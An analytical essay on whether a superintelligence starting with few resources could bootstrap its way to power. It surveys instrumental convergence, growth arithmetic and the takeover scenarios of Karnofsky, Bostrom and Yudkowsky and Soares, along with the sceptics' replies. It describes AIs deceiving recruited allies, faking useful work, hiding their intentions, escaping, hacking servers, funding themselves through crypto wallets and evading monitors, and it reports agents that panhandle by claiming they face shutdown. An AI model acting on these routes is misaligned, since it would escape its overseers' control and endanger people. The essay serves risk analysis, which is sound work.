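# Is a Superintelligence Limited by Its Means? Planning, Execution and the "Do More with Less" Argument

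## The question and the ideas it needs

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how far a very intelligent machine would get if it started with few resources. Besides thought, a plan needs money, computers, machines, materials, energy, labour, access and time, which together make up the planner's *means*. Some researchers think great ability would soon make up for a shortage of means, while others think the shortage would stop any plan, however good. The dispute comes up mostly in the debate about catastrophic risks from AI, because it bears on how dangerous a hostile system could be and how soon.

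Suppose that an AI runs on a rented server and has a sound design for a factory that makes electric motors, but has no land, staff or money. People who think ability can overcome a lack of means expect the factory to be built. The AI would sell programming work online, spend the fees on more computing, and redesign the plant so that a first version fits into a leased workshop, where hired workers could assemble it from instructions. Sceptics expect that the factory won't be built. They think banks and landlords would require a legal person to sign, machine tools would arrive months after the order, the first motors would overheat because of a fault that wasn't visible in the drawings, and the server rent would be due at the end of the month.

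### Ability, power and what lies between them

A *superintelligence* is an AI that exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including engineering, programming and bargaining. A chess program on a phone already exceeds them, but only at chess. The wording of this definition is close to that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a system would kill everyone. One reply, in Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), is that "intelligence is not the same as power".

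That reply depends on the distinction between capability and power. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and the tools for it. *Power* is its ability to change the world as it stands. A surgeon stranded on an island without instruments is as capable as before, but she has lost nearly all of her power.

A loose definition of intelligence can accidentally settle whether superintelligence brings power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. As Patel (2026) later recognized in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, this definition makes Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "more intelligent" to mean only better at such things as planning, learning and communicating, and doesn't include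 success in reaching objectives. Under his definition, whether superintelligence brings power is an empirical question.

Patel's answer is that power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. This is good evidence that capability alone doesn't give a person power, but it is weaker evidence about machines. People differ little in intelligence compared with how far a superintelligence would exceed them. And as a reader replied under Patel's essay, a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and pass memories between the copies.

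Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, adds a third concept, control, between the two. He defines it as the set of actions that an agent can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access. In his scheme, control limits the effect an agent can have, so even a perfect mind has next to no effect on anything outside it if it can neither act nor communicate. A fool with the right access can have a very large effect.

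*Bootstrapping* is using limited means to gain greater means, then repeating the process. A trader bootstraps by selling fruit from a barrow, buying a van with the profit and then opening a shop. The industrial version is robots that make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this loop will start later and run more slowly than the one in which AI helps to improve AI. Part of the reason is that, it estimates, efficiency doubles every one to four years for robots but in a year or less for AI algorithms.

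A *bottleneck* is the step that limits the speed of a whole process, however fast the other steps become. A restaurant with one oven, for example, gains little from a tenth cook. For AI systems, an obvious candidate is construction. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that electric power, cooling and data centres expand only as fast as new facilities can be built, so software may come to need more computing than they can supply.

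Whether a bottleneck binds tightly depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one makes up for less of the other, like gas and electricity for heating a house. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, like cooks and ovens. Most real pairs lie somewhere in between, and the position matters a great deal. Take a research effort in which machines can do a share $\alpha$ of the tasks and only people can do the rest. Let $L$ be the amount of human labour, and let $\sigma$, a number below 1, measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortfall on another. With unlimited computing, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity still cannot rise above

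$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and no task can substitute for another ($\sigma$ close to 0), unlimited computing makes people at most ten times as productive. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the ceiling is a hundredfold, and as $\sigma$ approaches 1 it rises without limit. Two people can therefore agree that human labour is the bottleneck and still disagree by a factor of ten, or far more, about how high that ceiling is.

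### Why almost any goal gives a reason to gather means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their makers deliberately counteracted the tendency. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), this harmless goal therefore gives the robot a motive to break into computers and rob banks. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro reduced the list of resources to space, time, free energy and matter, more of which helps with almost any goal.

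The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones, because some things are useful for nearly everything. Bostrom counts resources among these things in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He extends the point even to an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as this didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

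Critics have challenged the step from "would be useful" to "would be pursued". In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He then models what an agent with randomly drawn desires would rationally choose. He finds a tendency to favour choices that keep more choices open later, but no general tendency to acquire resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that most people pursue some money, few rob banks for it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control of humanity, so an argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would go to that extreme. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He concludes that power is a convergent goal,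 but that this often predicts little about what an agent will do, because its options may have no clear ranking by power. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments concern an agent's motives and don't show that it has the means to act on them. An agent may have an excellent reason to acquire a factory and no way of doing so. Bostrom himself notes that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that using what they have to get more isn't worthwhile, and that the same may hold for agents that face rivals of similar strength.

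So motive and ability are separate questions, though the answer to one affects the other. If gathering means takes a lot of time and money, Bostrom's caveat applies, and a rational AI on a rented server may do better to get on with its task. If it takes little of either, the chance of great power that interests Tarsney is closer, and the incentive to gather means is stronger. People have made a similar argument to Gallow in conversation, saying that superintelligences will pay the costs of acquisition because for them the costs will be low. He objects that a cost is whatever the agent does not want, so the claim assumes something about its desires. That objection is fair as far as desires go, but the dispute over means is about how many hours, dollars and tonnes of steel a factory takes, which doesn't depend on anyone's desires.

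### The two views

The strongest short version of the *"do more with less" argument* is that thought can both reduce the means a plan requires and obtain more of them. A system that is better than people at engineering, trade and persuasion will need less for any given plan, gain more from what it already has, and be able to use each gain in the next step. On this argument, starting with few means therefore limits the system only temporarily.

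The *resource objection* is that plans act on the world only through machines, materials, trials and other people's consent, and intelligence cannot supply these quickly or at will. Even a brilliant design, for example, cannot be built without land. Once planning is no longer the bottleneck, better planning therefore adds little.

"Do more with less" is a label for a family of arguments, and someone can accept one while rejecting another. Bostrom comes close to the phrase when he describes better technology as a way to build more structures with "fewer or cheaper materials and less energy", which is a claim about efficiency. *Intermediate Superintelligence* makes the more modest claim that able workers find shorter paths to a goal and that their savings multiply. For example, a program with twice as many components as it needs, each twice as slow as it should be, takes four times as long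 to run. In Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn far more from existing data than scientists do, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories, which is known as bootstrapping. Other arguments in the family have the AI earn money, persuade people to help, or steal, and showing that it can write more efficient software would not show that it can do any of these.

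The two views are also less opposed than they sound, because much of the disagreement is about speed. If "temporary" can mean thirty years, most sceptics could accept the "do more with less" argument without changing their minds about anything practical.

### Three questions that evidence can answer

*How far does thought replace means?* Better thinking can replace means in some tasks, as when a better algorithm does the same job on fewer computers. Other tasks have a physical limit. An average man can lift 20 kilograms or more in each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and another advanced robot hand only 4, according to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*. Perfect control software would not change what those hands can hold. Luuk built a simulation of the research case, in which an agent makes progress by testing ideas and intelligence affects only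 which idea it tests next. An agent that always chose the best available idea finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each test took a hundred. Its choices were already perfect, so only quicker tests could have helped. But Luuk fixed the length of a test in advance, so the simulation can't show whether a cleverer agent would find a quicker test, as the other side expects.

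*How fast can a small stock of means grow?* Turning a thousand dollars into a billion takes about twenty doublings, which is under two years at one doubling a month and about two decades at one a year. The answer depends on the doubling time, which is hard to estimate and may not hold as the stock grows, since a method that doubles a thousand dollars may do nothing for ten million.

*Does the stock grow before others notice and resist?* Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and finally takes over the world. Kraus identifies places in the story where somebody could have stopped Sable, with tighter security or with cheap AI monitors that read its messages. He adds that billions of other capable AI agents may exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people will not know how to keep those agents on their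 side either. Resistance can also come from a bank's fraud department or a competitor who cuts prices. Growth makes secrecy harder, since a billion dollars attracts attention that a thousand does not. An AI that could replace most means with thought would have less to hide, so the answer depends partly on how far thought can replace means.

### What the answer changes

Carlsmith's argument for catastrophic risk separates two steps that popular versions combine. The first is that some AI systems seek power over people in harmful ways, and the second is that this scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. The dispute over means mainly concerns the second step. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that every step in his argument would come true by 2070, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent.

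A hostile superintelligence might be dangerous at once if it needed very little, or if the machinery for a disaster already existed and only weak authorisation checks prevented its use. Luuk calls the second route a "disaster waiting to happen". In either case, precautions would have to be in place before anyone switched the system on. Alternatively, the system might become dangerous only after years of building. Forethought observes that many routes to a takeover run through new physical infrastructure under AI control. Faster industrial growth would shorten that period, but factories and power stations are hard to conceal, and governments could watch for them.

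Alternatively, the AI might be dangerous only if people gave it the means. This may be the most likely case, and it still gives reason to worry. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that AI systems already drive cars, trade stocks and operate military drones. The worry he describes rests partly on how much power people will have given such systems by the time any of them misbehaves. Limits on access also weaken over time. Operators expand a system's role once it has proved useful, and some deployments let it obtain more resources by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore warn that the initial restrictions are incomplete evidence about the boundaries that will hold later. Luuk concludes that restricting what AI systems may do and know protects people better than limiting intelligence alone. He concedes that this protection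 is weaker where everything that matters is digital, because tests there take seconds and don't require waiting for materials to be delivered.

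## The argument that a capable AI can widen its own means

An AI would have to do four things to get from a rented server to a motor factory. It would have to choose a plan it could start with the means it had, and get more out of each dollar, processor and hour of labour than people usually do. It would also have to gain new means by earning money, persuading people, hiring them or taking what it needed. Finally, it would have to reinvest those gains, so that each round began with more than the last. Writers on AI risk have made versions of this argument since at least 2006, and some of its steps have much better support than others.

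### Choosing a plan that fits

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, answered the claim that intelligence is no match for guns or money by pointing out that both are products of intelligence. Anyone who had compared the animals of the savannah by their claws, teeth and armour would have bet against humans, who won by inventing other ways to fight. Similarly, an AI with few means doesn't have to copy a rich company's plan. If it has no land, it could sell its motor designs to a firm that already owns a factory.

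Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence can save time. He imagines a civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms as quickly as possible. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a human would be in a similar position, with a year of thinking time for every 31 seconds outside. He sketches one route the AI might take, in which it works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made molecules from commercial laboratories, and uses them to build molecular-scale machinery, all in about a week. He offers this only as a route he can imagine, and adds that a more capable mind would find a better one.

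In that sketch, the week begins once the AI can solve the protein folding problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the structures of most proteins in 2020, but this did not lead to molecular factories. That suggests much of the difficulty lay in the later steps, including the laboratory trials that thinking may or may not be able to replace. It doesn't refute the sketch, because AlphaFold is a narrow program and not a superintelligence.

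Some critics doubt that better planning is worth much in an unpredictable world. To look further ahead, a planner must consider a fast-growing number of possibilities, and for many kinds of forecast the number of measurements needed grows exponentially. This is why weather forecasts get worse the further ahead they go. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts these limits but points out that humans may be far from reaching them. That seems right, though it leaves open how far an AI could surpass us in any particular field.

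The room for clever strategies also varies from task to task. A chess grandmaster has no advantage at noughts and crosses, because there are no clever moves left to find. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, acknowledges that its argument that AI could take over works only if the real world offers a large and complex space of strategies. Making money obviously offers such a space. There may be many ways to refine a tonne of copper, but all of them need ore and energy.

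A capable planner will often find a plan that needs fewer resources, but this doesn't show that a given goal can be achieved within the planner's means. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* complains that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a superintelligence would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need. Until someone does, the claim that a suitable plan exists rests mostly on the observation that people have repeatedly been surprised by what turns out to be possible.

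### Getting more from each dollar, processor and hour

In a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its power to bring about the outcomes it prefers, divided by the resources it uses. A commenter described this efficiency as "doing more with less". A follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's similar definition of intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time.

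These definitions are reasonable, but they can't support the argument. If intelligence means doing more with less, then a superintelligence does more with less by definition, just as Stalin was a genius by Patel's old definition. Its proponents still have to show that a system which is very good at engineering, programming and planning would also need much less money and labour.

*Intermediate Superintelligence* gives a mechanism. People carry out a complex task by dividing it repeatedly, until each piece is simple enough to do in one go. Inefficiencies at different levels multiply, as in the oversized program that took four times as long to run, and a large project has many levels. Suppose a director divides the work into parts, managers divide each part into jobs, and engineers divide each job into tasks. If better judgement reduces the number of pieces at every level by a factor $f$, then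 over $n$ levels the work falls by a factor of $f^n$. A 20 per cent advantage at each level makes the whole project about two and a half times as efficient over five levels, and about six times as efficient over ten. A twofold advantage at each of five levels makes it 32 times as efficient.

The essay illustrates the value of a short path with an old puzzle. Two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? One can add up the fly's trips, each a fifth as long as the one before, using the formula for an infinite series. It is simpler to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly answered at once, then explained that he had summed the series. A quick enough mind can succeed with a bad plan, and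 a superintelligence might have both the speed and the better plan.

The same mechanism can produce thresholds, where a small gain in ability brings a large gain in results, because a task slightly too hard for one system may be straightforward for a slightly better one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses a similar point against the view that AI will stay weak because the computation needed rises steeply as problems get harder. Competition can also magnify small advantages, since a firm that can always bid 2 per cent below its rivals may win nearly all the contracts.

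This applies only to work that thinking can shorten. As *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out, a skilled crane operator can't lift faster than the crane allows. If half of a project's time goes on cranes, deliveries and drying concrete, then even planning that cut the other half to nothing would only double the project's speed. *Intermediate Superintelligence* leaves open how large the gain would be in AI research, treating a factor of three and a factor of a thousand as both possible. Much depends on whether researchers are overlooking breakthroughs that the existing data would support.

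### Turning computers into a workforce

An AI can also get more from computers by using them to run copies of itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, bases his version of the argument on this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes an AI with only about human ability, able to do any work a person could do remotely, and asks how many copies its developer could run.

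Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to train the first such system and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run one copy. The computing that went into training would then be enough for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 300 million years of one copy's work. The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and equal to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money for more hardware and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have, which could soon bring their number into the billions.

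The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the two inputs, and both are uncertain. Karnofsky took them from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing AI needs by comparison with the brain, and he chose values that suit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the computing needed to run a copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Raising that figure alone tenfold would reduce the number of copies to 30 million. But he notes that using the report's central estimates for both inputs would increase the number, because the computing needed for training would rise by a larger factor.

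Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on the number of AI copies. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They expect that once computers can do a task at all, they will soon do it in large volume, as happened with calculators and speech recognition. They therefore think little time would pass between AI becoming capable enough for a million copies to take over and a million copies existing.

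The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it measures the amount of work, not its value. *Intermediate Superintelligence* questions whether a million Einsteins would achieve a million times as much as one, since they would spend much of their time on routine jobs or waiting for experimental results. The copies also run on somebody else's computers. Karnofsky's 300 million workers belong to the developer until the AI finds a way to use them for its own ends, so they add to its capability but not yet to its power.

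### Earning, persuading, hiring and taking

Bostrom's 2014 book has the best-known list of abilities that would help an AI widen its means. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI could steal hardware and money by hacking, recruit helpers through manipulation and earn income through economic productivity. It wouldn't need all six abilities at first, because an AI that was good at AI research could build the skills it lacked.

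Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system with such an ability could almost certainly widen its means. For example, a system that was better at business than all of humanity together wouldn't be short of money for long. But we can infer much less from Bostrom's list of superpowers about a system that is only somewhat better than the best people, and such a system may have to make the first gains.

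*Earning* looks like the easiest place to start, because so much paid work already happens online. AISafety.info cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a billionaire on paper without anyone learning who he was, or even whether he was human. The example shows that a person can become very rich anonymously, but it is a less convincing example of gaining means, because the fortune took years to appear and depended on many people deciding that bitcoins were worth buying. As far as anyone can tell, Nakamoto has hardly spent any of it, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had tried to spend it on factories.

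Karnofsky and AISafety.info both suggest financial trading, but research on human expertise gives some reason for doubt. Sotala reports a classification by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters develop real expertise, while stock brokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts generally don't. The difference comes largely from feedback. Weather forecasters face the same task repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. An AI gathering means would want to trade, choose recruits and guess its opponents' intentions, which all resemble the work of the second group. Its human rivals would be poor at these things too, and very fast trading does give quick feedback. But where feedback is scarce, extra intelligence may help less than it does in chess.

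*Persuading* and *hiring* people would let the AI act physically and legally through them. In Karnofsky's account, AIs recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises, and reward them with inventions and trading strategies. The allies rent servers and buy property, which become an "AI headquarters" where the AIs can work without risk of shutdown. Because the property officially belongs to people, the authorities might struggle to see what was happening. AIs could also stay on their developer's servers and fake the signs of useful work.

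This is Karnofsky's answer to the objection that people could unplug the machines. He admits that it is speculative, and he assumes that AIs all over the world want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. He also considers a world in which people run very few AIs. A single escaped copy might break into some servers, recruit a few allies and pass for a small trading firm, with the world's spare computers available for it to expand into. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere". Both scenarios are weakest in their reliance on allies, because each recruit could report the AI to the police, and the risk grows as the AI recruits more people.

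AI agents have already made crude attempts at persuasion. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, describes agents bombarding the news site Futurism with pleas for $20, claiming that they will otherwise be shut down and sometimes pretending to be children. The agents could receive money because anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can use it, whereas a bank account normally requires a verified person or company. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that the technical parts for an AI that supports itself in this way already exist. The AI receives payments into its own wallet and spends them on computing, storage and fees. It can keep running as long as its expected income covers those costs and it keeps a reserve for months when income falls short. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls this a "digital metabolism" and describes Spore.fun, a platform launched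 in 2024 where agents issue their own tokens to pay for their upkeep and produce successor agents. Some of these agents have died out under market pressure.

According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, an AI agent with the right hardware can seal the keys to its wallet so that even the person who deployed it can't take them out. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an agent with a wallet still runs on a model and servers that their operators can switch off. Income therefore gives an AI a budget, but to be independent it would also need a secure place to run.

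*Taking* resources doesn't require consent. Karnofsky thinks that security holes are widespread and that competent people can find many of them, so a large population of AIs could find more. An AI can use stolen computers at once, without waiting for them to be built or delivered, but their owners may want them back. Theft is probably most useful for running the first few copies of an AI and least useful for getting anything that has to stay in one place for years, such as a factory.

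### Reinvesting the gains

Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases. In the first, human researchers do most of the work of improving a "seed AI". In the second, the AI does most of that work itself, so its intelligence grows rapidly. It also acquires any superpowers it still lacks. In the third, it prepares in secret by making a robust long-term plan, hiding its intentions and, if necessary, escaping. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps by killing the humans who could oppose it.

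In this sequence, the AI becomes far more intelligent than people before it starts gathering its own means. The first two phases run on the developer's computers, electricity and money, which the developer has strong commercial reasons to provide. A shortage of means would therefore hardly matter until the third phase, when the AI would already have abilities that no human start-up has ever had. But if the growth in intelligence stalls for lack of computers or experimental results, the AI has to start gathering means with much more ordinary abilities.

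Writing on Overcoming Bias after Bostrom's book appeared, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that machines would probably become better than people at almost all mental tasks. But he doubted that one machine, built by one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go within weeks from losing to a single human to overpowering everyone. The rest of the world would also be reinvesting, and would have far more to invest. To pull ahead, the project would have to grow much faster than everybody else for long enough to make up the difference.

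How long that takes depends on the rate of growth. Suppose an AI starts with a stock of means worth $R$, needs $K$ for its plan, and increases its stock by a steady proportion $r$ each month. The number of months it needs is

$$t = \frac{\ln(K/R)}{\ln(1+r)}.$$

As an illustration, and not a forecast, take an AI that starts with \$10,000 and needs \$1 billion.

| Growth per month | Growth per year | Months to reach \$1 billion | Months saved if the plan needs only \$100 million |
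|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.4-fold | 389 | 78 |
| 10% | 3-fold | 121 | 24 |
| 30% | 23-fold | 44 | 9 |
| 100% | 4,096-fold | 17 | 3 |

At 10 per cent growth a month, the AI takes about ten years to afford a \$1 billion plan. Even finding a plan that costs a tenth as much saves only two of those years, while raising the growth rate to 30 per cent saves more than six. To save as much time at 10 per cent growth, the AI would have to cut the plan's cost to about \$655,000. So skill at making money grow usually helps more than skill at economising. The exception is a plan the AI can afford from the start, like Yudkowsky's molecular machinery, to which the formula doesn't apply.

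The growth rates are the weakest part of the example. Even 10 per cent a month more than triples the stock every year, and very few businesses keep that up for a decade. Growth also tends to slow as the stock gets bigger. A freelance programmer, for example, can run out of customers. Suppose growth slows smoothly as the AI approaches the maximum its methods could yield. If \$1 billion is 90 per cent of that maximum, the slowdown adds about 24 months at an initial rate of 10 per cent, which cancels the whole benefit of a tenfold cheaper plan. If the maximum is \$500 million, the AI never reaches its goal by those methods and has to find others. Proponents of the "do more with less" argument expect it to find them, for example by moving from programming to trading and then to manufacturing.

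The formula also leaves out opponents. If the AI runs a 2 per cent risk of discovery and shutdown each month, it has about a 41 per cent chance of lasting 44 months and a 9 per cent chance of lasting 121. Faster growth would therefore get the AI to its goal sooner and leave less time for discovery, but it would probably also attract attention. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined an AI that traded its way to a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make buyers turn up in person and sign on paper, rather than let a single trader become so dominant.

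Bostrom's concept of a "wise singleton" shows how much depends on these omissions. A wise singleton is an agent that is patient, careful about risks to its own survival and free of opponents, and Bostrom asks what abilities would be enough for it to spread eventually through much of the reachable universe. The threshold appears to be low, and human abilities would already suffice. A lack of means is therefore temporary for a planner with unlimited time and no opponents, even one no cleverer than we are, but an AI on a rented server has neither advantage.

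### The savannah and the head start

Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts that an AI could widen its own means by pointing to human history. A handful of humans started with nothing on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, even though "we're not that smart". They argue that a superintelligence should be able to do the same, especially since it can start with the industry people have already built.

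Early humans are evidence that a species can bootstrap from almost nothing, but poor evidence that it happens fast. Very roughly, if a population of 10,000 became one of 8 billion over 70,000 years, it doubled about once every 3,500 years. For nearly all of that time people had brains much like ours and no metal, writing or cities. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* argued that the enormous growth in human abilities over the past 20,000 years came from accumulated culture (language, writing and techniques passed down through generations) and can't have come from greater intelligence. *Superintelligence 8* also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that brains grew much more before humans appeared, without bringing comparable power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and us to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be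 more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

Intelligence was of some use even in the Stone Age. Another reader replied that early humans spread across the whole planet and chimpanzees didn't, which suggests a large advantage in adaptability. The first reader agreed, and added that stone tools, clothes and fire had been enough to settle in other climates. But the objection still weakens the analogy, because if people owe most of their power to thousands of years of shared learning, a clever newcomer can't expect to get the same power by thinking alone.

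People train AI systems on a large part of what humanity has written down, so an AI doesn't have to reinvent metallurgy or bookkeeping. This alone only puts it level with human experts. Its advantage would come from breadth, because a single AI could know every field and combine them, which no person can do. It lacks the knowledge that nobody has written down, and there is a lot of that in manufacturing.

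Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to "piggyback" on human infrastructure at first. It can run on our computers and take control of our industrial machines, so it doesn't need to build a supply chain from scratch. It can then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to develop biotechnology, until it no longer needs people. Another of their supplements, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, explains why they expect the later stages to look unfamiliar. A scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess most of the inventions of the next hundred years.

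This is the best answer to the comparison with early humans, because it removes most of the work that took them so long. An AI would need to get control of parts of an existing industrial economy rather than create one. Small groups who seized or won control of large societies, such as the conquistadors, are therefore a closer comparison than early humans.

An AI that uses human industry also depends on the people who run it. Factories and power stations need operators, repair crews and deliveries, and data centres need all of these and electricity. Until the AI has machines that can maintain and replace themselves, it has to keep the people who do this work, and keep them from finding out that they are working for something that plans to replace them. A company's AI that its owners trust could get through this period easily. An escaped AI would have to keep its servers running and its suppliers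 paid until it had built the replacements, and nobody has a good estimate of how long that would take.

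## The argument that plans fail without real-world resources

Sceptics expect an AI that tried to gain more resources to get stuck long before it could do without human operators. They usually give some mixture of four reasons. Most of a person's power comes from the surrounding society, so one clever mind adds little. People can refuse to give a capable machine any power. Physical projects depend on long supply chains and the agreement of many people. And no mind, however intelligent, can predict certain things far ahead.

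These reasons imply different kinds of limit. A law of physics would constrain an AI permanently, a late delivery would only delay it, and a landlord's refusal would stop it until it found another landlord who agreed.

### How much one mind adds

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The essay argues that an AI could not quickly make itself far more intelligent, but its reasons apply just as well to an AI trying to gather resources. Chollet thinks intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he wrote. In his view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt when the other machines still set the pace. His main evidence is that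 people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, which he thinks they would if the brain were what mattered.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates the point with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes almost entirely from other people's intelligence. Millions of people made small discoveries and passed them on, and banks and phones let him benefit from their work. Somebody twice as clever as Bob would probably earn more and could buy a larger share of the same technology, but she wouldn't have technology twice as good.

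Grace's other example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to produce better weapons by itself.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a similar argument about tools. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he describes new machines as the product of a large system of tools in which human ingenuity is only one component. Engineers already rely on programs that do calculations no person could, which has produced continued growth but no sudden explosion. In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), he adds that progress comes from many small advances that make one another possible. For example, better materials help people harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and better materials. *The intelligence explosion revisited*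 (2018) uses the Greek word *techne* for the wider ability to solve problems with technology, and keeps "intelligence" for what an individual mind can do.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He points out that Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so we can learn little from it about what a very different mind could do. He argues that, by Chollet's reasoning, someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees could have concluded that no human would ever walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but says we can't infer from this whether it needs three decades or three days.

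His best example is the board game Go. Human skill at Go was built up over generations of games and teaching, and no single person could reinvent it and then beat the masters. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself, and was far better than any human within three days. This refutes the general claim that one system can't overtake what a civilisation has learned. But AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules and could play millions of games inside a computer, whereas an AI building motors doesn't have a complete set of rules for how motors fail.

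Yudkowsky also gives rough figures for how much its surroundings would hold an AI back. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, with computers but no new physical experiments, he guesses that progress might speed up only 50 times. If only the computers became a thousand times faster, he would expect progress to speed up at most five times. So he accepts that there are bottlenecks but disputes how severe they are. He expects intelligent agents to find ways round them, as people must have done, since the world economy has kept growing and didn't run out of wheat in 1200. That growth is good evidence about civilisations, which had centuries and millions of people to work on each shortage, but weaker evidence about one AI on a rented server.

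Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what society knows and at coordinating with one another. Her argument therefore applies to a small number of AIs, and doesn't rule out great progress by a society-sized population of them. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would far outnumber the staff of the Manhattan Project. However, most of that staff built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Copies of an AI could have replaced the physicists, but the project would still have needed workers to build the plants.

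The lack of a society behind it would seriously limit an AI only somewhat cleverer than people, but this limit would probably end once the AI could run enough copies of itself. Chollet has since suggested a permanent limit. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes hardly any difference. Towell thinks this is mostly wrong. If Chollet is right, there is a maximum that any planner can achieve with given means, but people may still be far below it.

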